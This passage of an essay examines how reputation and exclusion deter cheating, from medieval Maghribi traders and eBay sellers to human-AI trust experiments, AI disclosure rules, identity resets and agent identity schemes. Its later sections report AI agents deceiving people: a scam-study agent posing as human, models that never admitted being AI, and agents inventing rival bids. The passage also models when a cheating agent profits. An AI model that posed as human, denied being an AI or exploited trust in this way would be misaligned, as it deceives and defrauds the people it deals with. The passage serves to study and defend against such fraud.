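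*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) explains how pure self-interest could lead a merchant in Tunisia to turn away a useful agent who had cheated someone in Egypt. Suppose an agent earns 10 a year and could steal 50. An agent in good standing expects ten more years of work from the traders as a whole, so theft would cost him 100 in future pay. An agent whom everyone else already shuns has only his present employer to lose. If that employer will need him for three years, theft costs him 30, so he steals. The employer would have to pay him about 17 a year to keep him honest, and does better to hire someone else.

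The boycott therefore doesn't require merchants to make sacrifices or punish those who break it, but it does require them to expect that others will join. If they believed that only the victim would refuse to hire a known cheat, he would have as much future work to lose as anyone else, so other merchants would have no special reason to refuse him.

The evidence comes from letters, accounts and court papers that survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. In one letter, Abun ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, complained that no one had been "repudiated as much as I have been". He later cleared his name but still struggled to find partners, so a boycott could outlast the accusation. Another trader, Khalluf ben Musa, sold a merchant's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with the merchant,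 although no law required it and he was planning to do less business with him. Greif takes this as a sign that Khalluf cared what the other traders thought.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of the examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that a web of trusted associates helped some traders with enforcement. Some of the dispute is about the meaning of single words. For example, they read Abun's letter as evidence of an accusation in a court of law, but Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall where people gathered.

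Greif counts at most four lawsuits over agency among Maghribis in all the sources his critics cite. They answer that the collection is biased, because the storeroom was meant for texts in Hebrew script, while Muslim courts kept their records in Arabic. He responds that many Arabic documents survived there anyway, and that the traders would have mentioned any other lawsuits in their letters, which are full of business and personal news. According to his web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, his critics called the legal system the main means of enforcement in 2008, but by 2012 held that the evidence allowed no sensible conclusion about its relative importance.

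Counting lawsuits can't settle the matter because, as Greif points out, there may be few of them either because courts are useless or because they are so effective that hardly anyone risks cheating. His description of the courts' powers is more informative. Jewish courts had trouble reaching agents who moved abroad, awarded no damages and could take years over a case. One merchant spent about ten years trying to get an account from a partner before giving someone a power of attorney to pursue the partner.

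Yet traders also used courts and gossip together. A trader in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent of keeping the proceeds of a sale and appealed to the court several times without success. He then threatened to tell Jewish communities in east and west what the agent had done. Meanwhile, people who owed the agent money withheld it. The lawsuit seems to have mattered more for making the accusation public than for getting a judgment.

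The historian Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, takes a middle position. She finds that the business community used reputation to enforce agreements, but rather differently from how Greif proposed. Her book on the same merchants (Goldberg, 2012) describes their use of both gossip and legal mechanisms. Her position fits the surviving cases better than either extreme. Those cases show that a bad reputation could harm a trader widely, but not how much cheating the fear of it prevented.

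### What a seller's record is worth

*The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested the value of a reputation in an online marketplace. An established dealer with an excellent record sold matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, one lot under his usual name and the other under a new name that buyers had no reason to connect with him. Since the seller and the goods were alike, the record could account for the difference in price. Buyers were willing to pay more when they dealt with the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

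Whether this premium keeps a seller honest depends on how many more lots the seller plans to sell. If a lot sells for $50 and costs the seller $30, a seller who takes the payment and sends nothing saves $30. If the fraud destroys the seller's reputation, each later lot sells for about $4 less, so the loss exceeds the gain only after at least eight more sales. A seller who plans to stop after three would lose only about $12, although a refund or a ban could still make the fraud unprofitable.

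In a second test, Resnick and colleagues compared new seller names with and without bad ratings. One or two negative ratings did not affect the price, even though these names had few positive ratings to offset them. Buyers apparently paid more for a long good record but treated newcomers the same whether or not they had complaints. If so, the protection came mainly from the lower prices that all newcomers had to accept, much like the opening phase in Graser and colleagues' model. The study covered one dealer selling one kind of goods, and it measured what buyers would pay, not whether the record kept the dealer honest.

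### Where the defences seem to work

The Ju/'hoansi and the Maghribi traders lived very differently, but in both cases a cheat kept the same name and dealt with people who knew one another. A Ju/'hoan with a reputation for laziness could visit another camp, but relatives and exchange partners linked camps up to 150 kilometres apart. Abun could write to other ports, but his correspondents there had already heard about him. About 15% of the content of the traders' letters dealt with other traders' conduct. On eBay, where buyers are mostly strangers, the published record substitutes for shared acquaintances only while the seller keeps the same name.

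These defences also depend on cheats having something to lose, as two of the Maghribi lawsuits show. In one, a trader had sent his brother to Fustat with a large quantity of goods. The brother became the student of an alchemist, who ran up a large debt and fled, and the authorities seized the goods. The brother later recovered them by bribery, and the trader had to ask the court to help him get them back. The brother saw his future in alchemy, so he had little reason to care whether merchants would hire him again. In the other, the partner who avoided giving an account for ten years had made a large profit by trading with Byzantine merchants. Both cases fit Greif's prediction that agents cheat when the gain is unusually large or future work matters little to them, but two cases can only illustrate it.

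Of these studies, only the eBay experiment varied reputation while keeping the seller the same. The others don't establish which is cause and which is effect. For example, Wiessner reports that the Ju/'hoansi groups with the most discreet leaders and the mildest forms of criticism were usually the most harmonious and stable. Restraint may have kept the peace in those groups, but people who already get along also find it easier to be restrained.

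## Can people tell good AI partners from exploitative ones?

The Ju/'hoansi criticised people they lived beside, and Maghribi merchants could ask about an agent before hiring him. A person who gets a message from an unfamiliar AI agent usually has neither advantage, and may not even realise that the sender is a program. To recognise an exploitative agent, people may therefore have to judge both whether the partner is an AI and whether it will cheat. Most experiments so far concern the first judgement, but partner choice depends on the second, because avoiding an AI that would have dealt fairly does not prevent exploitation.

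### Generous bots without labels

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, ran three experiments with 975 people to study how people choose between human and AI partners. In each round, one player, the selector, has 10 points and meets two candidates. The selector can send both candidates the same question and read their replies before giving all 10 points to one of them or keeping the points. Points given away triple to 30, and the chosen candidate decides how many to return. The selector gains points if the candidate returns more than 10. Everyone is anonymous and the pairings change every round, so selectors can learn what kinds of candidates exist but cannot track any one candidate across rounds.

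Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In the first experiment, half of the groups had only human candidates. In the other half, five of the ten candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and nobody told the selectors which ones. The bots received the rules but no instructions on how to play.

The bots returned 19.1 points on average, while the people in the same groups returned 11.4. The bots' returns also varied less and matched their promises more closely, and their replies were about two and a half times as long. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds in which one was available, and the more profitable candidate in 76% of all rounds. Even in the second half of the game, real selectors chose the more profitable candidate only 63% of the time. Over the whole game, they chose people slightly more often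 than bots, and they made the best available decision less often than selectors in the all-human groups (57% compared with 68%).

The reason is that selectors expected almost as many points from people (12.8) as from bots (13.7). Jiang and colleagues modelled how these expectations changed and found that selectors attributed the behaviour of one kind of candidate to the other. A stingy person lowered selectors' expectations of bots, and a generous bot raised their expectations of people.

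These bots were more generous than people, so the experiment shows how recognition fails but not how exploiters fare. The same confusion would presumably help an exploitative bot, since people would share the blame for its behavior. In the all-human groups, candidates returned an average of 12.3 points. If some candidates were bots that returned nothing, and selectors could not tell them from people, handing over the 10 points would earn selectors more points on average than keeping them only if bots made up less than 19% of the candidates. Above that share, selectors would do better to keep the points, and honest candidates would lose partners.

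Selectors could not rely on the length of a reply for long, either. Long replies were a good sign of generosity in this experiment because no stingy candidate was trying to imitate them, but an exploitative agent can write a long reply as easily as a generous agent can.

### What selectors learned from labels

In the second experiment, some groups saw icons that marked each candidate as a person or a bot. The third experiment repeated the second with 18 rounds instead of 10. The table gives the selectors' choices in four cases:

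| Experiment | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, bots unlabelled | 1–9 | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Second, bots labelled | 1–2 | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Second, bots labelled | 6–10 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Third, bots unlabelled | 10–18 | 50% | 41% | 9% |

Labels at first led selectors to prefer people to bots, although they did not expect bots to return less. By the second half of the game, they preferred the bots. They could now form separate expectations for bots and people, and they came to believe the bots' promises while discounting people's. The same reversal happened in the longer experiment.

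Without labels, selectors in the longer experiment also chose people less often, but Jiang and colleagues report that they tended to keep their points instead of switching to the bots. Selectors with the least accurate expectations were more likely to withdraw. The withdrawal was modest, since selectors still gave their points to somebody in about 91% of the later rounds. But it happened in groups where half of the candidates were generous, so confusion about partners can lead people to miss good partnerships even when nobody is exploiting them.

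Learning was easier in this experiment than it would be elsewhere because, at the end of each round, selectors saw what both candidates had decided to return, including the one they had turned down. Outside the laboratory, people who refuse to deal with an AI agent rarely find out how it would have treated them, so a mistaken prejudice can go uncorrected.

An older experiment suggests that the prejudice can also survive repeated contact. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot that used a learning algorithm, and sometimes lied about which it was. Players cooperated more with bots than with people, but only if they believed the bots were human. Disclosing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about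 10 percentage points, and players never got over their bias. Telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot as if it were human made no difference. These players each had a single partner, whereas Jiang and colleagues' selectors could compare people and bots side by side, which may be why only the selectors changed their minds.

The selectors learned the average behaviour of all the candidates with the bot icon. Jiang and colleagues point out that this gave individual people little reason to become more generous, because a generous person improved the reputation of all the human candidates and got only a small part of the benefit. The people in the second experiment returned less as the game went on. The same problem would arise among AI agents. If most of them deal fairly, people will have some trust in any agent with the same label, and an exploitative agent can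 take advantage of that trust without having helped to earn it.

### The price of looking like an AI

A label can also disadvantage its bearer considerably, even when it carries no information about conduct. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people bargained online in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could close a deal by agreeing on a split for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. All the players were human, but each saw the other two labelled as human or AI and did not know their own label.

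In groups with both labels, players marked as AI earned 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players marked as human. Exclusion accounted for less than a third of the gap. Players marked as AI were in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players marked as human, but they got worse terms when they were included. The difference began with the opening offers, in which players marked as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. The earnings gap persisted in deals that all three players accepted.

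The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. Half of the participants read that the AI was acting on a person's behalf, which might have made them more generous, but the gap was nearly the same for them as for the others (14.8 pence compared with 16.0). Godazgar and colleagues could not quite rule out a modest effect of this description.

The AI label in this experiment had nothing to do with how a player would behave, so any distrust it caused was a false alarm, and the players who lost money because of it did so through no fault of their own. Newcomers on eBay also got lower prices than an established seller, but they can escape the discount by building up a record. The players marked as AI did not escape their disadvantage after ten rounds with the same people.

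The penalty also gives controllers a reason to hide that their agents are AI. In this game, a player marked as human earned about a fifth more than one marked as AI, so a controller who discloses honestly may earn that much less than one who passes an agent off as human.

### A free rider hidden in the total

People can also know which partner is an AI without knowing whether it contributes. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) placed 236 people in groups of three, with a bot as the fourth member. In each of ten rounds, everyone had 100 tokens to keep or put into a common pot, which grew by half and was shared equally. Some groups believed the fourth member was human, and others believed it was an AI. The bot gave everything, matched the group's average from the previous round, or gave nothing. After each round, participants saw only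 the group's total and their own earnings.

Suppose three people put in 40 tokens each and the bot puts in nothing. The pot of 120 grows to 180 and everyone gets 45 back, so each person ends the round with 105 tokens and the bot with 145. A participant who gave 40 can work out that the other three players gave 80 in total. But that could mean that two gave 40 each and one gave nothing, or that all three gave a little under 27.

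Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, much as they do in all-human groups. Neither the label nor the bot's strategy made a significant difference. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 5 tokens. They are less certain about the effect of the three strategies, because only about 40 people experienced each combination of label and strategy.

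A free-riding bot did not drag its group down, but nobody identified it, and it took its share of the pot in every round. Participants who knew that the fourth member was an AI tended to rate it as trustworthy and fair, and most thought it had contributed to the group's success. These ratings are averages across all three kinds of bot, and about a third of the bots never gave anything. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, no number of excluders could protect a group whose members could not see what anyone did. Groups like those in the experiment would be just as defenceless, even if the AI were clearly labelled.

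Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label might have mattered if participants had seen individual contributions. That seems likely, given how differently the bargainers treated opponents when they could see both the labels and the proposals. Showing each member's contribution could therefore expose a free-riding AI, but it might also make people less generous towards an AI that contributes its share.

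### Trust in a partner that rarely cheats

People do not always treat a partner worse when they know it is an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the rest against one another. Those who played the AI knew it was an AI. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

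Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. When people chatted before every round with another person instead, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less than with the AI, although the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

They also seem to have been less on their guard with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best fitted each participant's choices when the players could chat before every round:

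| Strategy | With the AI | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | about 0% | 40% |

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so many participants never had to decide how to respond to a betrayal. We can't tell from the data whether those participants would have retaliated or kept cooperating. When partners did defect, participants carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

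Whether an exploitative agent gains from such trust depends on how many people never retaliate. A game lasts five rounds on average, so an agent that always cooperates with a cooperative partner earns about 150 points. An agent that always defects earns 185 points from someone who never retaliates, but only 105 from someone who defects for the rest of the game after the first betrayal. If 40% of people never retaliate and the rest all respond in this way, constant defection earns an average of 137 points. If only 15% never retaliate, it earns 117. Constant defection earns more than cooperation only when more than 56% of people never retaliate.

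Those figures assume that the agent stays for the whole game. If it instead defected and moved to a new partner each round, it could get 37 points every time the new partner cooperated from the start, and one short chat was enough to get many partners to do so.

It was reasonable for these people to trust GPT-5.2, because it mostly did what it said, and nobody benefits if people refuse to cooperate with an agent like that. The danger is that people who learn to trust well-behaved assistants will also trust an agent that sounds just like those assistants but has a different controller. The experiment didn't test this, because the same model played every game against people and behaved well in nearly all of them.

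### Kindness before the cheat

Romance-baiting scams exploit trust of this kind, though the victims believe they are dealing with a person. In the week-long test by Gressel and colleagues, participants texted with a trained university employee and an AI agent, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It split its messages into short bursts, waited before replying, made small typing errors and went offline at night. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, a stand-in for the scam's fraudulent investment.

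Participants trusted the agent more than the human and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener. When it forgot someone's name, the person accepted its apology for being forgetful. One participant suspected that such caring answers came from an AI and asked, but believed the agent's claim that it was typing between work projects.

The difference in compliance is roughly ten people against four, so the percentages are imprecise. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle, and some participants may have found one more useful. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. On the other hand, most participants were connected with a university and were probably more used to digital technology than typical victims.

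After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since people who know the answer reinterpret oddities they had explained away. The task was also easier by then, because participants knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI and only had to compare them. During the week, they had no reason to wonder whether either was an AI.

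People may get better at spotting an AI when they are looking for one. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students played a chat game in which every student had an AI double that tried to pass as them. Players voted on whom to eliminate, and the share of votes that went to AIs rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second, even though the students had supplied more personal details and the doubles resembled them more closely. The rise could be due to chance. Students shifted from judging writing style towards asking about things the AI couldn't see, such as the colour of the wall. That works for children in the same room, but someone chatting with a stranger online can seldom check the answer. These students also knew from the start that half of the players were AIs.

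Even with perfect detection of this kind, Gressel and colleagues' participants would not have known what their partner wanted, because the agent was only friendly until the seventh day. The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters. The filters flagged none of them, because each message looked harmless. Insiders said that in real operations, low-level workers build the relationship and senior staff take over to extract the money. An agent that replaces the low-level workers may therefore never ask for money, and the victim can have only good experiences with it.

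A week of kind messages doesn't reveal a partner's intentions the way the choice of die did for Martin and Cushman's students, because a sincere friend and a patient fraudster would send much the same messages. The victim needs information from outside the conversation, such as a report from someone who has seen how such a conversation ends.

### What disclosure rules can supply

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed some other parts of the Act, but the transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Older generative systems had until 2 December to start marking their output in machine-readable form. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for missing that deadline at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide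 turnover, whichever is higher.

In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) says that providers of agents that negotiate, make purchases or write to people must design them to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The agents must give this notice by the first contact and disclose that they are artificial whenever someone asks. One prominent notice will usually be enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice and AI companionship. Providers can skip the notice where the partner is obviously an AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly because people find it increasingly hard to tell when they are dealing with one.

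The duty to answer truthfully addresses a real weakness. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions they had written for their agent, then asked each one in five ways whether it was an AI. No model admitted it in 300 conversations, though the models dated from 2024 and 2025 and current ones may behave differently. The duty falls on the companies that provide AI systems. The scam operations already use some of these companies' models, so the duty could hamper even a fraudster who doesn't intend to obey the law. But a fraudster can switch to an openly available model and remove its safeguards.

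If honest agents disclose that they are AI and exploitative ones don't, the label could even steer people towards the exploiters. In a hypothetical group of 100 strangers offering a deal, 60 are honest people, 30 are honest agents that identify themselves as AI, and 10 are exploitative agents posing as people. Someone who picks at random has a 10% chance of choosing an exploiter. Avoiding everyone labelled AI, as the bargainers did to some extent, leaves 70 strangers, including all 10 exploiters, and raises the chance to about 14%.

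An exploitative agent can also comply with the rule. The agents that invented rival quotes and supplier bids in the vending simulations could have said they were AI at the start of every message. If one in ten openly labelled agents cheats, a person who refuses them all turns away nine honest agents for each cheat avoided. The Commission warns that complying with Article 50 does not show that the use of a system is lawful. The article also does not cover exchanges between agents whose output is not meant to reach a person, so it may do little to help someone whose shopping agent is dealing with a seller's dishonest agent.

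The more useful part of the disclosure is the name of the person or company behind the agent. The label "AI" covers millions of agents with different controllers, but other people may have dealt with the same controller before, and their pooled experience could help people tell a clumsy agent from an exploitative one. The Commission suggests that agents should prove their identity where feasible, for example with credentials from a digital wallet. This would make it harder to impersonate an honest company. But the next partner can recognize an exploitative controller by its verified name only if earlier victims have reported what happened and the controller still uses that name.

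## What does exclusion cost an AI agent that can return under a new name?

Online sellers and AI agents can often drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called an identity reset or whitewashing. Cephu could not have done this. If the students in Cinyabuguma's experiment could have rejoined their group under a new number in the next period, the threat of expulsion would have deterred hardly anyone.

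### Who bears the loss

When a marketplace bans an AI agent, the controller loses the business that the agent's name would have brought in, but the program loses nothing comparable, because the controller can run the same software under another name or delete it and start a new copy. For now, exclusion can deter cheating only if the controller notices the lost income and cares enough to change the agent.

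Finding the right party to exclude can be hard. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI calls because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. A ban on the programs still running might well miss the one responsible.

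Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for agents, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human. "Thick" identity picks out lasting AI entities with stable goals, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. Thin identity is probably more useful to people deciding whom to deal with, because an agent's controller decides whether to start another copy, whatever happened to the last one.

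### Why newcomers pay for free names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how cooperation changes when people can freely take new names. In its model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to help the other, with b = 2 and c = 1. Everyone can look up what was done under any name. After each round, a share α of the players leaves permanently and an equal number of newcomers arrives.

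If names are permanent, a simple rule sustains full cooperation: help everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can refuse to help, keep the 1 unit that helping would have used, and return in the next round as an apparent newcomer whom everybody helps.

The remedy, called "dues", is for newcomers to help veterans, players with clean records, even though veterans sometimes don't help them. With α at 0.1, each player has a 10% chance of leaving after each round and stays for ten rounds on average. Veterans must then withhold help in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A cheat who returns under a new name earns about 1.11 less in the next round than a veteran would. After accounting for the chance that the cheat leaves before that round, the expected loss is 1, the same amount the cheat saved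 by cheating.

The same dues apply to honest newcomers. They recover about half later, as veterans, and lose a net 0.53 or so out of lifetime earnings of 10, or about 5%. If players stay for only five rounds on average, the loss is 11%. Dues are therefore a heavier burden where there are many newcomers, as is likely in an open market for AI agents. Dues still waste less than an opening phase in which both partners withhold help, because the veteran benefits from what the newcomer gives.

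Two other rules could in theory spare honest newcomers from dues, but mistakes undermine both. Under the first, everybody stops cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats, so a single vandal, or one player who presses the wrong key, would end cooperation for the whole population. The second charges dues only after a round in which somebody cheated. But if each of 1,000 players makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, only about one round in 23,000 would be free of apparent cheating, so newcomers would almost always face dues.

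Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better than dues, where veterans take from newcomers. Keeping an old name must be worth enough more than starting under a new one, or somebody will cheat and restart. Dues create that difference with the least waste because they transfer benefits from one player to another. When agents can change names freely, even a perfectly honest newcomer therefore has to face distrust.

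### When sellers can erase their ratings

People may not be wary enough of newcomers. In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, Wibral (2014) had 288 students in Bonn play up to 20 rounds of a trust game like Wu and colleagues'. Buyers sent up to 10 points, and sellers decided how much of the tripled sum to return. In two of the three versions, buyers then rated the seller as good, neutral or bad, and later buyers saw the ratings. In one of those two, sellers could erase their ratings at no cost and appear as new. Some students joined partway through, so a seller marked as new might actually be new.

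| | No ratings | Ratings that sellers can erase | Permanent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | 5.16 | 6.00 | 7.04 |
| Buyers' average profit on what they sent | 16% | 36% | 61% |

Erasable ratings seem better than none and worse than permanent ones. With only eight sessions of each version, most of the differences between neighbouring columns are borderline significant, and the difference between 5.16 and 6.00 could easily be due to chance.

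Sellers erased their ratings in 28% of the rounds in which they could, mostly when they had one more bad rating than good. Sellers with that record received 3.29 points on average, while sellers marked as new received 4.88. After the first round, 90% of the sellers marked as new were old ones who had erased their ratings. Buyers could not tell these returning sellers from real newcomers, and lost 10% of what they sent to the former but made 40% on the latter. This hurt the real newcomers, since new sellers received 7.38 points when ratings were permanent.

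The distrust was still too mild to stop the cheats. Sellers with more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 points a round, compared with 18.39 for those with more good than bad. When ratings were permanent, the two groups earned about the same. In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, dues are high enough that nobody resets on purpose, but these buyers kept trusting new sellers despite losing money on them on average.

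Many of the sellers also acted on scruples, which a fraudster's agent is unlikely to do. In the last round, when a good rating could no longer help them, 11 of the 34 sellers who received points still gave the buyer a profit of at least 50%.

### A reputation worth spending

Some of Wibral's sellers seem to have built a good reputation in order to exploit it. Those who kept a name for several rounds before erasing it usually gave buyers a profit at first and a loss in the final round. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this strategy for AI agents.

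Their model describes an agent's record by two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level measures how good its ratings are, and maturity measures how much evidence is behind them. Together they determine how much business the agent attracts, v. In the version that Gatta and colleagues simulate, v is the square root of the product of the two numbers, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.01 gets only a tenth of the business of an agent with perfect ratings and a long record.

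An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of business. A dishonest one takes a share θ of the money that customers have entrusted to it, pays k for the identity reset, and starts again with a small volume of business v₀. Let β be the value today of a dollar earned next month. If records change very slowly and the agent stays honest after the reset, honest operation is better when

fv/(1 − β) > θv − k + βfv₀/(1 − β).

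The left side is the value of all future fees under the current name. The right side is the one-off gain from cheating, minus the cost of the reset, plus later fees under the new name.

Suppose that an agent can attract at most $100,000 of business a month. With the values that Gatta and colleagues use as their baseline, the fee is then 6%, the agent can steal 70%, a reset costs $5,000, and a new name attracts $1,000 a month. Let β be 0.9. The two sides come out as follows:

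| Business per month | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $2,540 |
| $30,000 | $18,000 | $16,540 |
| $60,000 | $36,000 | $37,540 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 |

The agent stays honest while it is small and cheats once its business exceeds about $44,600 a month. A growing reputation brings it more business, which raises the fees it would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal in the same proportion. With β at 0.9, an endless stream of fees is worth ten months' fees today, while a theft brings in almost twelve months' fees at once, so only the fixed cost of the reset keeps the small agent honest. More generally, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β). In such a market, the best-established agent has the most to gain by stealing from the customers who choose it.

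If β is 0.95, future fees are worth twenty months' fees, and the agent stays honest at every size. At $100,000 a month, honesty is worth $120,000 and cheating about $66,000. A controller who expects to close down soon is like the impatient agent, because later fees are worth little to it. These numbers are made up to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't evidence of how common such temptation is in real markets.

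The formula also assumes that a restarted agent stays small. If the agent can rebuild its reputation, even the patient controller may cheat. Suppose the controller steals $70,000, pays $5,000 for a reset, builds up a new name and steals again. Ignoring the effort and income of the months in between, this cycle is worth more than $120,000 if the controller can repeat it every 15 months or sooner. False ratings would speed up the rebuilding, and a controller can also prepare a second name while still using the first.

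Even so, banning a name does more than a bad review. Suppose each new report counts for a tenth of an agent's reputation level. One damning report lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.9, and the agent loses only 5% of its business because its long record still counts. Banning the name takes away 99% of that business in the example, though the controller can return under a new one. Accordingly, in most of Gatta and colleagues' simulations, cheating was the better choice at fewer reputation levels when cheats had to start again than when they could keep a damaged name.

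### Fees and deposits

Charging for names is a direct way to make resets expensive. An entry fee would replace dues, so honest newcomers could expect fair treatment from the start. But Friedman and Resnick point out that the same fee is a heavier burden on the poor than on the rich. In their example, players stay for ten rounds on average, so full cooperation is worth 10 to each of them, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. To deter the rich from cheating and paying again, the fee would have to be about 111, eleven times what the poor could gain by joining. A well-funded fraud operation would be among the rich players, and an individual with one honest agent would often be among the poor.

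Honest agents eventually get a forfeitable deposit back. Suppose each agent must deposit 8% of its monthly business, and its controller could otherwise earn 3% a month on that money. If β is 0.9 and the agent does $100,000 of business a month, the $8,000 deposit lowers the value of cheating from $65,540 to about $57,500, just below the $57,600 that honesty is now worth. The controller gives up $240 a month, or 4% of its fees. A new agent with $1,000 of monthly business deposits only $80, so a proportional deposit is much easier on newcomers than a flat fee.

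Larger deposits also have drawbacks. Gatta and colleagues find that they lead honest agents to put less effort into their service, because extra business becomes less profitable. If the money could have earned more than 1 − β elsewhere (10% a month in the example), a larger deposit can even make cheating more tempting for agents with very good reputations. But it never turns an honest agent into a cheat, at least in their slow-moving model.

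Somebody must also decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. Friedman and Resnick mention such bonds only in a footnote, where they note that this decision requires a central authority, which people online often distrust. If the authority wrongly took an honest agent's $8,000 deposit once every hundred months, the mistakes would cost the agent's controller another $80 a month on average.

Escrow reduces how much an agent can steal. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, a client pays in advance, but the agent gets the money only after an evaluator approves the work. If this lowered the share that an agent can steal from 70% to 55%, cheating would not be worthwhile at any size in the example, even for the impatient agent. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK* that attackers could compromise the evaluator, and describe the standard as a draft with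 limited use in early 2026. The standard's proposers had cited more than $3 million, an unaudited figure, in payments made between agents on one platform without escrow or verification.

### Tying an agent to someone who can pay

An agent can keep the same name and build a long public record without revealing who controls it. ERC-8004, a related Ethereum proposal, gives each agent an entry in a public registry where clients can leave feedback. But Gatta and colleagues point out that the entry need not lead to any real person or company, and that a new one is cheap.

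Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "identity binding", in which somebody checks who a person or company is and then links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for purposes such as legal action. An earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), would give an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. It describes these identifiers as most justified where systems make financial transactions or contact real people.

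Suppose binding let marketplaces recognise a controller behind any name, and they banned it for good after one theft. The patient controller that planned to steal every 15 months would get only its first $70,000, less than the $120,000 it could earn honestly. The ban would not stop the impatient controller, because the $70,000 it can take now is more than the $60,000 its honest fees are worth to it. In that case an identifier helps only if victims can use it to recover their money.

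Pooling several agents under one verified name has a similar limit. A controller with ten agents would risk the fees of all ten by cheating with one. But it could cheat with all ten at once, and the ratio of gains to losses would then be the same as for a single agent.

Arbel and colleagues want victims to have something to recover. Their "algorithmic corporation" would be a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It would hold its own money and computing power, and victims could sue it. Each of its legal acts would have to carry a digital certificate, so no one could dispute which company had acted. Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to create similar "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). But owners could abandon a company that has no money and start another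 under a new name. The arrangement therefore protects victims only if these companies must hold enough assets, or if people can see the owners' earlier companies.

Identifiers also have to work beyond the provider that issues them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one provider's domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. With only local identifiers, an agent banned by one provider can join another with no visible history. People can also strip identifying data from content and may be able to remove watermarks, as Chan and colleagues note. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, open-source software that lets anyone run an agent on their own machine with any model. There may then be no company able to check who the user is.

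### One name for each person

A community can also keep a cheat from returning without knowing who the cheat is. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, argue that disposable identities cause more of the trouble than anonymity does. Proof-of-personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a distinct human being, address this by limiting each person to one name. If a person let an agent act under that name and the agent cheated, the person would have no second name to give it.

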